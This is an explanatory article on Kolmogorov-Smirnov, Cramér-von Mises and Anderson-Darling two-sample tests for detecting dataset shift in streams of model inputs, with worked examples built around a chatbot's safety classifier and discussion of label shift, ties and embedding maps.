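# Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises and Related Two-Sample Tests for Detecting Dataset Shift in Streams of Model Inputs

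## What a two-sample test compares in a stream of model inputs

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of measurements plausibly come from the same population. Engineers use such tests to look for dataset shift, a difference between the data on which they built and checked a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. They compare a stored sample of inputs from normal operation with a batch of recent inputs. If the two differ by more than chance would readily explain, the monitoring system raises an alarm.

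Checks before launch cannot replace this kind of monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that developers mostly run pre-release evaluations in controlled settings, which leave out the dynamics of real use. It also lists detecting drift (shift that develops over time) as an open challenge. There is little evidence from live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

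### A classifier for unsafe prompts

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a safety classifier in front of it. The classifier gives each incoming prompt a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe, and the company blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5. Before launch, its engineers collect 200 prompts from a trial with ordinary users and store them with their scores as the reference sample. After launch, they keep the 200 most recent prompts as the test window, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. The classifier does not change, so a given prompt always gets the same score.

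Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), for example, monitors four safety classifiers by comparing a fixed reference sample of scores with a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores.

A monitor can compare scores or embeddings. The score reduces a prompt to one number. The embedding is a vector that the network uses internally to represent the prompt, and it is much more detailed. In Leong's study, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier has an embedding of 768 numbers per prompt, and Llama Guard 3 has one of 4,096. The score is enough to show how a test works.

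### Why compare inputs and not errors

The company cares most about errors. The direct way to track them is to compare each decision with the correct answer, called the label, but labels are often late or missing. A bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repaid (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). For the safety classifier, someone has to read the prompt and judge it. Leong notes that such labels typically do not arrive in real time, so a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% would produce no error signal.

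*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measures how late labels delay a performance alarm. The simulated model handles 300 cases a day, and the alarm goes off when precision (the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged) drops more than 5% below its baseline. With immediate labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps, and with labels a month late, it never came. That last result is due in large part to the simulation's length of only about 33 days. Still, at 300 cases a day, a month's delay means about 9,000 decisions before the first feedback.

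Some labels never arrive, and the missing ones are not a random sample. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the example of lenders, who see repayment only from the applicants they accepted. Similarly, if the chatbot company's reviewers read only blocked prompts, they will find safe prompts that the classifier blocked by mistake but never the unsafe ones it let through. In medicine, the model's advice can change the outcome that was supposed to serve as the label (*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026).

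*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring after a prediction has gone out, when labels may become available, from monitoring just before, when there are none. A two-sample test on inputs needs no labels, so it can run at the earlier point.

### From two samples to a p-value

The null hypothesis is that the reference sample and the test window come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write this as p(x) = q(x), where p is the distribution behind the stored data and q is the distribution behind the new data. The alternative hypothesis is that p and q differ in any way.

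Next comes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the two samples move apart. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises statistics measure gaps between two cumulative curves, but the plain difference between mean scores will show the logic. Suppose the mean score is 0.08 in the reference sample and 0.12 in the test window, a difference of 0.04. Is that a lot? To find out, pool the 400 scores, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and note the difference between the new means. Do this 999 times. If 14 of the shuffles give a difference of 0.04 or more in either direction, then

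p = (1 + 14) / (1 + 999) = 0.015.

This is the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the observed arrangement, so with 999 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.001. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure with a different statistic on chest X-rays, comparing 200 reference images with 200 new ones using 999 shuffles.

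The engineers choose a significance level α in advance, commonly 0.05, and raise an alarm when p is at or below it. An alarm without a shift is a false alarm (a type I error), and α is the maximum probability of one in each test. At 0.05, about one test in twenty raises an alarm on an unchanged stream.

Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given shift is present. It equals one minus the type II error, the chance of a miss (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*). A test's power depends on the shift and on the number of inputs, as Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found with retinal photographs in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. Their best test detected a change in the mix of image quality in 14% of trials with 10 images, 47% with 50 and 100% with 500.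 When they changed the mix of men and women instead, the same test raised an alarm in 4% to 8% of trials at every size up to 500, roughly the rate expected from false alarms alone, though it did detect that shift with far more training data. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless one knows the test's power against the change in question.

A p-value of 0.015 is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has shifted, not the probability that nothing has shifted. The latter also depends on how common shifts are. Suppose one window in a hundred has shifted, and the test has 80% power at α = 0.05. In 100 windows we would expect 0.8 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

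All of this assumes that prompts are drawn independently, so that no prompt carries information about the next. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe the classical setup of machine learning as independent draws from a distribution that does not change over time. The null hypothesis covers only the unchanging distribution, and real prompts can be dependent even when their distribution stays the same. If one customer's script sends 60 near-identical prompts in a row, the window holds far fewer than 200 independent draws, but the shuffling procedure treats all 200 as independent. The p-value is then too small and the false alarm rate exceeds 5%, even if such scripts have always been part of normal traffic. Successive windows are also dependent, since each shares 199 of its 200 prompts with the one before.

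### Many tests at once

An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and a common approach is to run a one-dimensional test on each. With 768 coordinates and α = 0.05 for each test, a window with no shift would give about 38 false alarms on average (768 × 0.05).

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level, α, by the number of tests, K. The monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. Each test then has a probability of at most α/K of a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false alarm is at most K × α/K = α. This bound holds however the coordinates depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction.

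With 768 coordinates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/768, or about 0.000065. The shuffling recipe above can't reach that with 999 shuffles, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001; it would need at least 15,359. Leong describes a slightly looser rule, the Šidák correction, which sets each test's level at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K) and requires independent tests. Here it raises the threshold only to 0.000067. Bonferroni is conservative in practice because the tests are dependent. If many coordinates rise and fall together, the 768 tests amount to far fewer distinct ones, and the true false-alarm rate is well below α.

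### A changed population and a strange input

Suppose the reference sample contains 100 prompts about programming, 80 about schoolwork and 20 about medicine. Some weeks later, the test window contains 40 about programming, 80 about schoolwork and 80 about medicine. The share of medical prompts has risen from 10% to 40%, but a detector that examines prompts one at a time flags nothing, because each medical prompt closely resembles prompts in the reference sample. This is an aggregate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, whether or not any single input looks unusual.

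Now leave the mix of topics alone and let one bizarre prompt arrive, say 3,000 characters of random symbols. An outlier detector, which measures how far a single input lies from the reference data, should flag it at once. The two-sample test will almost certainly miss it. One prompt in 200 can move any proportion in the window by at most half a percentage point, whereas the luck of the draw alone moves a 10% share by about two points from window to window. (A test on the mean of some unbounded quantity, such as prompt length, could react to a single extreme value. Scores between 0 and 1 leave no room for that.)

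Koch and colleagues considered the first situation, in which a hospital may use a screening model mostly on one subgroup of the patients on whom its makers validated it. No individual image is atypical, so they judge conventional outlier detection unsuitable. The mix of patients still matters because their model's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detected) ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. Rabanser and colleagues describe a limitation in the opposite situation, where only a few inputs are abnormal. Their method cannot decide whether any given sample is abnormal, and the shift was hard to detect when they altered only a tenth of the images, so they suggested outlier detection for such cases.

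The two methods detect different things, and a monitor can run both. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose among fixed options, measures the distance from each input's embedding to its nearest neighbors in a reference pool. It also runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test over a window of the stream and compares how often each answer is predicted in a 50-item window with its usual frequency. It sets the alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of unshifted streams raise a false alarm, which is a stricter limit than 5% per test.

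### Kinds of shift, and the one that inputs do not reveal

X is the input and Y is the correct answer, here "safe" or "unsafe". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the standard classification of dataset shift, which follows from two ways of factoring the joint distribution: P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y).

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a chatbot launches in Singapore and starts to receive prompts in Singlish. The distribution of prompts has changed, but whether a given prompt is unsafe has not.

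Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, unsafe prompts become more common, but the mix of unsafe prompts doesn't change. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector, trained on data with 0.1% positive cases, that suddenly flags 5% of patients in January. More people have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before.

Label shift usually changes the distribution of inputs, and it also changes the probability of a label given an input. Suppose a phrase occurs in half of all unsafe prompts and in 1% of safe ones. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, the phrase appears in about 1.5% of traffic, and a prompt that contains it is unsafe with probability 34%. If the unsafe share rises to 10%, the phrase appears in 5.9% of traffic, and that probability rises to 85%. Real shifts also combine label shift with other changes. In Leong's experiments,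 the reference prompts are harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so an alarm there responds to both the changed share of harmful prompts and the new wording.

The remaining kind of shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and correct answer, while P(X) stays the same. Many authors call it concept drift, though usage varies. Hinder and colleagues report that any change in P(Y|X) is usually called "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift", and the two can occur together.

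No test on inputs can detect this kind of change when the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 200 reference prompts ask where to buy a particular chemical. The sale is legal, so the correct answer is "safe", and the classifier gives each of these prompts a score of 0.1. Then the government bans the chemical. The next test window has 20 such prompts with the same wording and scores, but the correct answer is now "unsafe" and the classifier lets all 20 through. If it was right on 190 of 200 prompts before the ban, it is now right on 170, so its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. The prompts, embeddings and scores have exactly the same distribution as before. The test uses only these, so it is as likely to raise an alarm as it would be with no shift, which means its power equals its false-alarm rate for any window size or statistic.

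Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans by changing the relation between applications and outcomes while leaving the applications alone. All the label-free monitors, which tracked features, scores and the model's confidence, registered a change of exactly zero in every time window. The setup guaranteed this result, so it confirms the argument but doesn't show how often the relation changes while the inputs stay the same. Many real changes probably affect the inputs too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise says that one can detect a change in the relation without labels only when the inputs change with it. For example, news of a ban might prompt more people to ask the chatbot about the chemical, and a large enough rise in their share would show in the inputs. The alarm would then be a response to the extra questions, and their number is a poor guide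 to how many answers the classifier now gets wrong.

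## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises statistics

Comparing mean scores misses any change that leaves the mean the same, such as half the prompts scoring higher and the other half lower by the same amount. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) and Cramér-von Mises (CvM) statistics can detect such changes because they compare the entire distributions.

Both start from the empirical distribution function. For the reference sample, F(x) is the share of scores that are at most x. With n scores, F starts at 0, rises by 1/n at each score and ends at 1. G(x) is the same function for the test window, which has m scores. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

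D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The CvM statistic adds up the squared gaps at all n + m pooled scores z and rescales the sum:

T = nm/(n + m)² × Σ [F(z) − G(z)]²

D = 0.2 means that, at some cutoff, the share of prompts scoring at or below it differs by 20 percentage points between the samples. T has no such direct interpretation, and its scale varies between programs, so a value from one program can't be checked against a critical value for another that scales T differently. Seldon's drift detector documentation, *Cramér-von Mises*, and Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, both define the statistic as the sum without the factor in front.

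Kolmogorov proposed the largest gap in 1933 as a statistic for comparing one sample with a fully specified distribution, and Smirnov developed the two-sample form later that decade. Cramér introduced the squared-gap criterion in 1928, as did von Mises in 1931. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Cramér-von Mises test*, Smirnov put it into the form whose null distribution is the same for all continuous data. The usual reference for the two-sample T is Anderson's *On the Distribution of the Two-Sample Cramer-von Mises Criterion* (1962). Others had already worked out how T behaves in large samples, and Anderson supplied the tables for small ones.

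### Ten scores by hand

In a small example, the five reference scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the five new scores are 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. We sort all ten scores together and track the empirical distribution function of each sample across them.

| Score | Sample | F | G | Gap | Gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | reference | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
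| 0.30 | reference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | new | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | reference | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | new | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | reference | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | new | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | new | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | new | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is D = 0.6. The squared gaps add up to 1.80, so T = 25/100 × 1.80 = 0.45.

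To get p-values, we need to know how often chance alone would produce values this large. If all ten scores come from one continuous distribution, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to the reference sample are equally likely. *A C++ Program for the Cramér-von Mises Two-Sample Test* (Xiao, Gordon and Yakovlev, 2007) represents each assignment as a walk through the sorted scores that steps up for each reference score and down for each new one. With five scores per sample, the gap is the height of the walk divided by five. For our ten scores, the heights are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

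D is at least 0.6 whenever the walk touches +3 or −3. Flipping every step after the first touch of +3 turns each walk that touches +3 into one that ends at +6, with eight steps up and two down. There are 45 such walks. Another 45 touch −3, and no walk touches both, because ten steps are too few to do so and return to zero. The exact p-value of D is therefore 90/252, or about 0.36.

T is at least 0.45 for 22 of the walks, which gives p = 22/252, or about 0.09. Twenty of these walks reach a height of 4 or 5 in one direction, and the other two are the observed walk and its mirror image.

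The p-value for D is four times that for T because D depends only on the largest gap, while T also increases when the gap persists. Of the 70 arrangements with a largest gap of exactly 0.6, none has a larger T than the observed one, in which the gap reaches 0.6 three times and never drops below 0.4 in between. If the reference sample were instead 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 and the new scores were 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, D would still be 0.6, but the gap would reach that value only once and then fall to 0. T would be 0.21, not far above its null average of 0.183 for samples of this size, and its p-value would be 92/252, or 0.37, almost the same as for D.

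Neither p-value in the original example is below 0.05. With five scores per sample, D is 0.8 or more by chance in 20 of 252 arrangements (7.9%), so a KS test at the 5% level can raise an alarm only when D = 1, which happens by chance 0.8% of the time. T takes more distinct values, so its test can raise an alarm whenever T is at least 0.49, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Because D takes so few values in small samples, the KS test is conservative and has less power.

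### Why only the ranks matter

The walk depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score by its logarithm, or by any other strictly increasing function of it, leaves D and T unchanged. If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and all orderings are equally likely. The null distributions of D and T therefore don't depend on the shape of the data, and one table of critical values works for safety scores, prompt lengths and every coordinate of an embedding, whatever their units.

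The drawback is that moving a score affects the statistics only if it passes other scores. In the example, raising the top score from 0.80 to 0.99 leaves them unchanged.

Listing every ordering is infeasible for samples of realistic size, since two samples of 200 have about 10^119 of them. Xiao and colleagues count them recursively, using a method that Burr proposed in 1963. A walk can reach a given point only from one of two neighboring points, so the program adds the tallies for those two and shifts them by the new squared height. Alternatively, the shuffling procedure samples orderings at random.

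### Critical values in large samples

For large samples there is a simple rule for D. Raise an alarm if

D > c × √((n + m)/(nm)), where c = √(ln(2/α)/2).

At α = 0.05, c is 1.358. For the chatbot company, with 200 scores on each side, the threshold is 1.358 × 0.1 = 0.136, so the two curves have to differ by nearly 14 percentage points somewhere. Enlarging the reference sample to 20,000 lowers the threshold only to 0.097, because the window of 200 is still noisy. With 200 observations on each side, a Bonferroni correction over 768 embedding coordinates raises c to 2.27 and the threshold to 0.227.

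The rule comes from a limit. Multiply the gap by √(nm/(n + m)) and plot it against u, the pooled rank rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the null hypothesis, the curve approaches a Brownian bridge, a random continuous curve B(u) that is pinned to zero at both ends and has variance u(1 − u) in between. The rescaled D approaches the maximum of |B(u)|, and

P(max |B| > c) = 2(e^(−2c²) − e^(−8c²) + e^(−18c²) − …).

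The first term alone gives the formula for c. At c = 1.358, the next term is less than one in a million.

T approaches the area under B(u)². This area has the same distribution as a weighted sum of squares,

Z₁²/π² + Z₂²/(2π)² + Z₃²/(3π)² + …,

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables and the weight on the j-th is 1/(πj)². The sum has a mean of 1/6 and exceeds 0.461 with probability 5%. Curry, Dang and Sang (2019), in *A rank-based Cramér–von-Mises-type test for two samples*, derive the same weights for a rank-based form of the test. The first term alone accounts for 92% of the variance.

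Anderson found the limiting distribution of T surprisingly accurate at moderate sample sizes, and more accurate than that of D. Burr (1964), in *Small-Sample Distributions of the Two-sample Cramer-Von Mises' W²…*, reports that p-values from the limit for T are within 35% of the exact values between the 10% and 1% levels, except when both samples have five observations. The worked example has samples of that size, and its p-value for T is about 0.053 using the limit and 0.087 using the exact count.

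The far tail matters more for monitoring, because a Bonferroni correction puts the threshold there. Burr found that between the 1% and 0.1% levels, the limiting distribution overstates p by a factor of up to about two. Xiao and colleagues give an example from a study of 12,558 genes with 43 patients per group, in which one gene had an exact p-value of 2.1 in a million but the limiting distribution gave 4.0 in a million. After correction for the number of genes, these become 0.027 and 0.050, which fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. A monitor that tests hundreds of embedding coordinates has the same problem if its windows are small. The error is conservative, so it hides shifts but does not create false alarms.

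### Which changes each statistic detects

The weights 1/(πj)² also show which kinds of change T detects well. Each Z_j compares the two samples by their average value of cos(πju), where u is the pooled rank. For j = 1, the cosine falls steadily from +1 at the lowest rank to −1 at the highest, so Z₁ responds to a shift in the centre. For j = 2, it is +1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, so Z₂ responds to a change in spread. Terms with higher j respond to finer detail, and a change confined to one tail has only a small effect on each of many such terms.

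Suppose a change moves the mean of only one Z_j, from 0 to 3. A test based on that component alone would detect the change with 85% probability, whichever component it was. But T gives later components much less weight. The change adds 9/(πj)² to T on average, which is 0.91 for a moved centre (j = 1), 0.23 for a changed spread (j = 2) and 0.10 for the third component, while the noise from Z₁ is not reduced.

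D has the same bias. The change adds a wave with a peak of 3√2/(πj) to the rescaled gap curve, and the test rejects only if the curve's largest absolute value exceeds the critical value of 1.358.

| Component that changes | Peak added to the gap curve | Average T | Average A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1, moved centre | 1.35 | 1.08 | 5.50 |
| j = 2, changed spread | 0.68 | 0.39 | 2.50 |
| j = 3, finer detail | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.75 |
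| *5% critical value* | *1.358* | *0.461* | *2.492* |

The last column shows the Anderson-Darling statistic, defined below. A shift in the centre raises T to more than twice its critical value, while an equally detectable change in spread leaves T below that value on average.

Tails are harder still. If the two distributions agree up to the 95th percentile and differ only beyond it, the population gap can't exceed 0.05, however far the top scores move. With equal samples, the KS threshold drops to 0.05 only at about 1,475 scores on each side. This is awkward for a safety classifier, since unsafe prompts sit in the upper tail of the scores. If the share of prompts scoring above 0.5 triples from 1% to 3%, the gap at that cutoff is just two percentage points. (A window that has only partly shifted dilutes the gap further.)

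Linden's simulations show the same differences. They compare two groups totalling 1,000 to 4,000 observations, with unequal weights that reduce the effective sample size to 60%. For a uniform shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, CvM had more power than KS, 62% against 54% at the largest sample size. To change the tails, Linden moved values around the 5th and 95th percentiles by up to five standard deviations. Even with 4,000 observations, KS detected this change in only 14% of trials and CvM in 7%, hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. Power was low because the displaced values passed few others, even when they moved far.

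KS did best when the gap between the distribution functions was confined to a narrow range of values. Linden moved values near the 25th percentile down and values near the 75th up, by up to 0.6 standard deviations, and left the rest almost unchanged. With 1,000 observations, KS had 45% power and CvM 15%. A narrow gap can have a high peak, which raises KS, but it adds few terms to the CvM sum. Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, found the same pattern with three groups. However, when Linden estimated the weights from the data and recalibrated the size of the changes, KS no longer had more power than CvM on this kind of change either.

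### The Anderson-Darling variant

The gap is naturally small near the ends, because both curves have to start at 0 and finish at 1. Anderson and Darling's statistic, published for one sample in 1952 and later extended to two, corrects for this. It divides each squared gap by u(1 − u), which is proportional to the variance of the gap under the null hypothesis:

A² = nm/(n + m)² × Σ [F(z) − G(z)]² / (u(1 − u))

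The sum leaves out the largest pooled score, where both the gap and the divisor are zero. A gap at the 5th percentile now counts 5.3 times as much as an equal gap at the median. In the limit, the component weights become 1/(j(j + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ..., and polynomials replace the cosines. These weights fall off more slowly than those in T, so the change of spread in the table raises A² to about its critical value.

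For the ten scores above, A² is 2.27, and 14 of the 252 arrangements give a value at least as large, so the p-value is 0.056. The three lowest scores all come from the reference sample and the three highest all come from the new sample, and A² gives this separation at the ends more weight than T does.

In Linden's simulations of tail changes, Anderson-Darling reached 91% power, compared with 14% for KS and 7% for CvM. It also matched or slightly beat CvM on the uniform shift. In Engmann and Cousineau's *Comparing Distributions*, which used data shaped like human response times, Anderson-Darling needed 233 observations per group to reach 80% power for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, while KS needed 360. For a small change in the asymmetry of the distribution, Anderson-Darling needed 377 and KS needed 768. These results give little reason to make KS the default for a stream of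 scores, except that D is easy to explain. KS can still do better when the change is narrow and local.

### Is Cramér-von Mises good at detecting a change of spread?

Seldon's documentation states that CvM can have greater power than KS against changes in higher moments, such as the variance. However, *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) finds that a CvM control chart of the kind Ross and Adams proposed is much worse at detecting changes of scale than one based on the Lepage statistic, which combines a test of location with a test of scale.

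Both are right, because they compare CvM with different tests. Curry and colleagues measured power on two normal samples of 50, using their rank-based form of CvM and a likelihood-based test that behaves like Anderson-Darling in large samples. They also used a test designed for each kind of change, the Wilcoxon test for the centre and Mood's test for the spread.

| Change in the new sample | KS | CvM type | Anderson-Darling type | Specialist |
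|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 0.5 standard deviations | 53% | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| Standard deviation × 1.5 | 12% | 14% | 24% | 66% |
| Standard deviation × 2 | 37% | 48% | 75% | 98% |
| Standard deviation × 3 | 88% | 96% | 99.6% | 100% |

CvM detects changes more often than KS in every row, as Seldon's documentation suggests. But when the standard deviation increases by 50%, CvM detects the change in only one trial in seven, while Mood's test detects it in two out of three. Curry and colleagues recommend neither KS nor their own test for changes of scale.

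A large change in spread can make only a small difference to the cumulative curve, so statistics that measure gaps between cumulative curves are less sensitive to it. For example, take two normal distributions with the same mean, one with 1.5 times the standard deviation of the other. Their cumulative curves cross at the mean, and the largest gap between them is only 0.097, at 1.2 of the smaller standard deviations on either side. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation produces a gap of about the same size.

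All this applies to symmetric data. In a skewed distribution, a change of spread usually moves most of the values in one direction, which Z₁ detects. With the heavily skewed Pareto distribution, Curry and colleagues found that CvM had 40% power against the smallest change they tried, compared with 31% for KS and 10% for Mood's test. Engmann and Cousineau's figures for changes of scale also involve a shift in the mean, because their distribution has a fixed lower end and stretching it raises the mean. KS needed only about 40% more data than Anderson-Darling there. Safety scores that crowd near 0 probably behave more like these skewed distributions. An embedding coordinate that is roughly symmetric around its mean is closer to the normal distribution, and a monitor that has to detect changes of spread in it should use Anderson-Darling or add a test of scale.

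### Tied scores

The argument from ranks holds only if no scores are tied, but classifier scores often are. A confident model gives most prompts a score very close to 0 or 1, and if the log keeps two decimals, more than half of the scores in a window may be recorded as 0.00. The order of those scores is lost, and each empirical distribution function has a single jump at 0.00.

Ties make the test based on D conservative. Breaking them at random would restore the usual null distribution. It would also add points within each block of tied values at which to measure the gap, so D could only grow or stay the same. With the ties left in, D therefore tends to be too small for the usual critical value. In the extreme case of a classifier with only two possible outputs, the large-sample rule gives a false alarm at most 0.7% of the time instead of 5%.

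Ties can make the false alarm rate of T too high or too low, depending on how the program sums. One way is to sum the squared gaps over all pooled scores, so that every score in a tied block contributes the gap at the block's end. For the two-output classifier, T then exceeds 0.461 in 7.8% of unshifted windows if two thirds of the prompts get the lower value, and in 1.3% if two thirds get the higher value. Relabeling the score from "probability unsafe" to "probability safe" would switch between these rates. A program that instead counts each distinct value once, and keeps the factor nm/(n + m)², would never raise an alarm, because T could not exceed 0.25.

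The Anderson-Darling formula of Scholz and Stephens, which Linden uses for three or more groups, includes a correction for ties. It counts each distinct value as many times as it occurs and subtracts a quarter of that number from the divisor. Linden still computes the p-values by shuffling, which works for all three statistics. Each shuffle keeps the tied values and recomputes the statistic with the same convention for ties, so the comparison is fair under any convention.

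Shuffling fixes the false-alarm rate but can't recover the order lost to ties. If the ties come from rounding, the engineers can avoid them by storing the classifier's raw output before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The ranks of the untied scores stay the same, and prompts logged as 0.00 can be told apart again.

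## Choosing what to test: inputs, embeddings or model outputs

The KS and CvM tests compare samples of single numbers, but a prompt is a string of text and an image is a grid of pixels. The monitoring system therefore first maps each input to one or more numbers, using the same map for the reference sample and the test window, and then runs a two-sample test on the results.

If the map from inputs to numbers turns two different input distributions into the same distribution of numbers, no test on those numbers can tell them apart, however many inputs arrive. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct, since a map from many dimensions to few gives many inputs the same values. They suspect that these shifts are very rare unless an adversary is looking for them, and they don't offer their method as a defense against attacks. With a fixed map, if the distribution of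 inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of the numbers, so the false-alarm rate stays where the engineers set it.

Engineers should fit the map on data that belong to neither sample. A map fitted to the reference sample may suit those inputs slightly better than others, so its outputs can differ between the two samples even when the stream has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their maps on training images and ran the tests on separate ones. Badea and colleagues used the same reference images for both, but they checked this setup on unshifted X-rays and got 3 alarms in 60 windows, the expected 5%.

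### What each map keeps and discards

The simplest option is to test the raw features. For images, this means one test per pixel value, so 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of digits need 784 tests, and 32 × 32 color pictures, which have three values per pixel, need 3,072. This keeps all the information about each pixel, but with 3,072 tests the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each one from 0.05 to about 0.000016, and a single pixel contains little information about what a picture shows.

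Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The monitor keeps each input's position along the first few directions. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, 32 components kept about 80% of the variance of small color photographs. A test on the kept components can miss a shift along the directions that PCA drops. Badea and colleagues created such a shift by moving 1,024-number embeddings along a direction outside the 64 components they kept. Their test raised no alarm in six trials, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.87.

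A random projection replaces the fitted directions with random ones, so each output is a randomly signed sum of some of the pixels. It takes little compute, needs no training data and roughly preserves the distances between inputs. But because the directions are random, a change in a few pixels gets mixed with the noise of many others.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks: an encoder that compresses the input to a short vector, and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the input from that vector. The monitor uses only the encoder, which keeps information that helps rebuild the input but tends to lose fine detail. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* uses a pretrained autoencoder to turn each chest X-ray into 512 numbers. An encoder with random weights can also compress the input, as a kind of nonlinear random projection.

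The last option is to use the deployed classifier itself. Its output probabilities reflect only what affects its decision, so a test on them will miss a change of topic or language that leaves the scores unchanged. Its hard decisions ("safe" or "unsafe") also leave out its confidence. The embedding from just before the final layer retains more information. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses this embedding to test windows of satellite and aerial images, and *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) splits a stream of embeddings into windows of 200 and reduces each with PCA.

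### When the classifier's outputs are enough

Testing the outputs is provably sufficient for detecting label shift. Lipton and colleagues call the method black box shift detection because it needs only the classifier's outputs and no knowledge of how the classifier works.

Suppose the chatbot company's classifier flags 80% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones. Label shift leaves the mix of prompts within each class alone, so these two rates stay the same. If π is the share of unsafe prompts, the share of flagged prompts is

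0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.75π.

The share of flags is 5.75% when 1% of prompts are unsafe and 12.5% when 10% are. Each value of π gives a different share of flags, and under label shift only π can change, so a test on the flags can detect any shift that a test on the full prompts could.

With more than two classes, the same equation holds for each predicted class i:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

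Here ŷ is the predicted class, y the true one, p the old distribution and q the new one. Lipton and colleagues prove that the predictions keep their distribution exactly when the true classes do, provided that three conditions hold:

- The shift is a label shift.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the old data.
- The confusion matrix, which lists how often each true class receives each prediction, is invertible.

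The classifier doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless the classifier flags safe and unsafe prompts at the same rate. The equation also estimates the new class shares. If 12.5% of prompts are flagged, the estimated share of unsafe prompts is π = (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 10%.

The proof concerns distributions and does not show how many prompts the test needs. In the example, raising the share of unsafe prompts from 1% to 10% raises the flagged share by only 6.75 percentage points. The KS threshold is 13.6 points for two samples of 200 prompts, and falls to 6.75 at about 810 prompts per sample. With a perfect classifier, the flagged share would rise by 9 points. A better classifier also helped when Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from one sample of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The KS test on the classifier's outputs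 gained power as they trained the classifier for longer. With half of the fives removed, it also had more power than a kernel test on the raw images.

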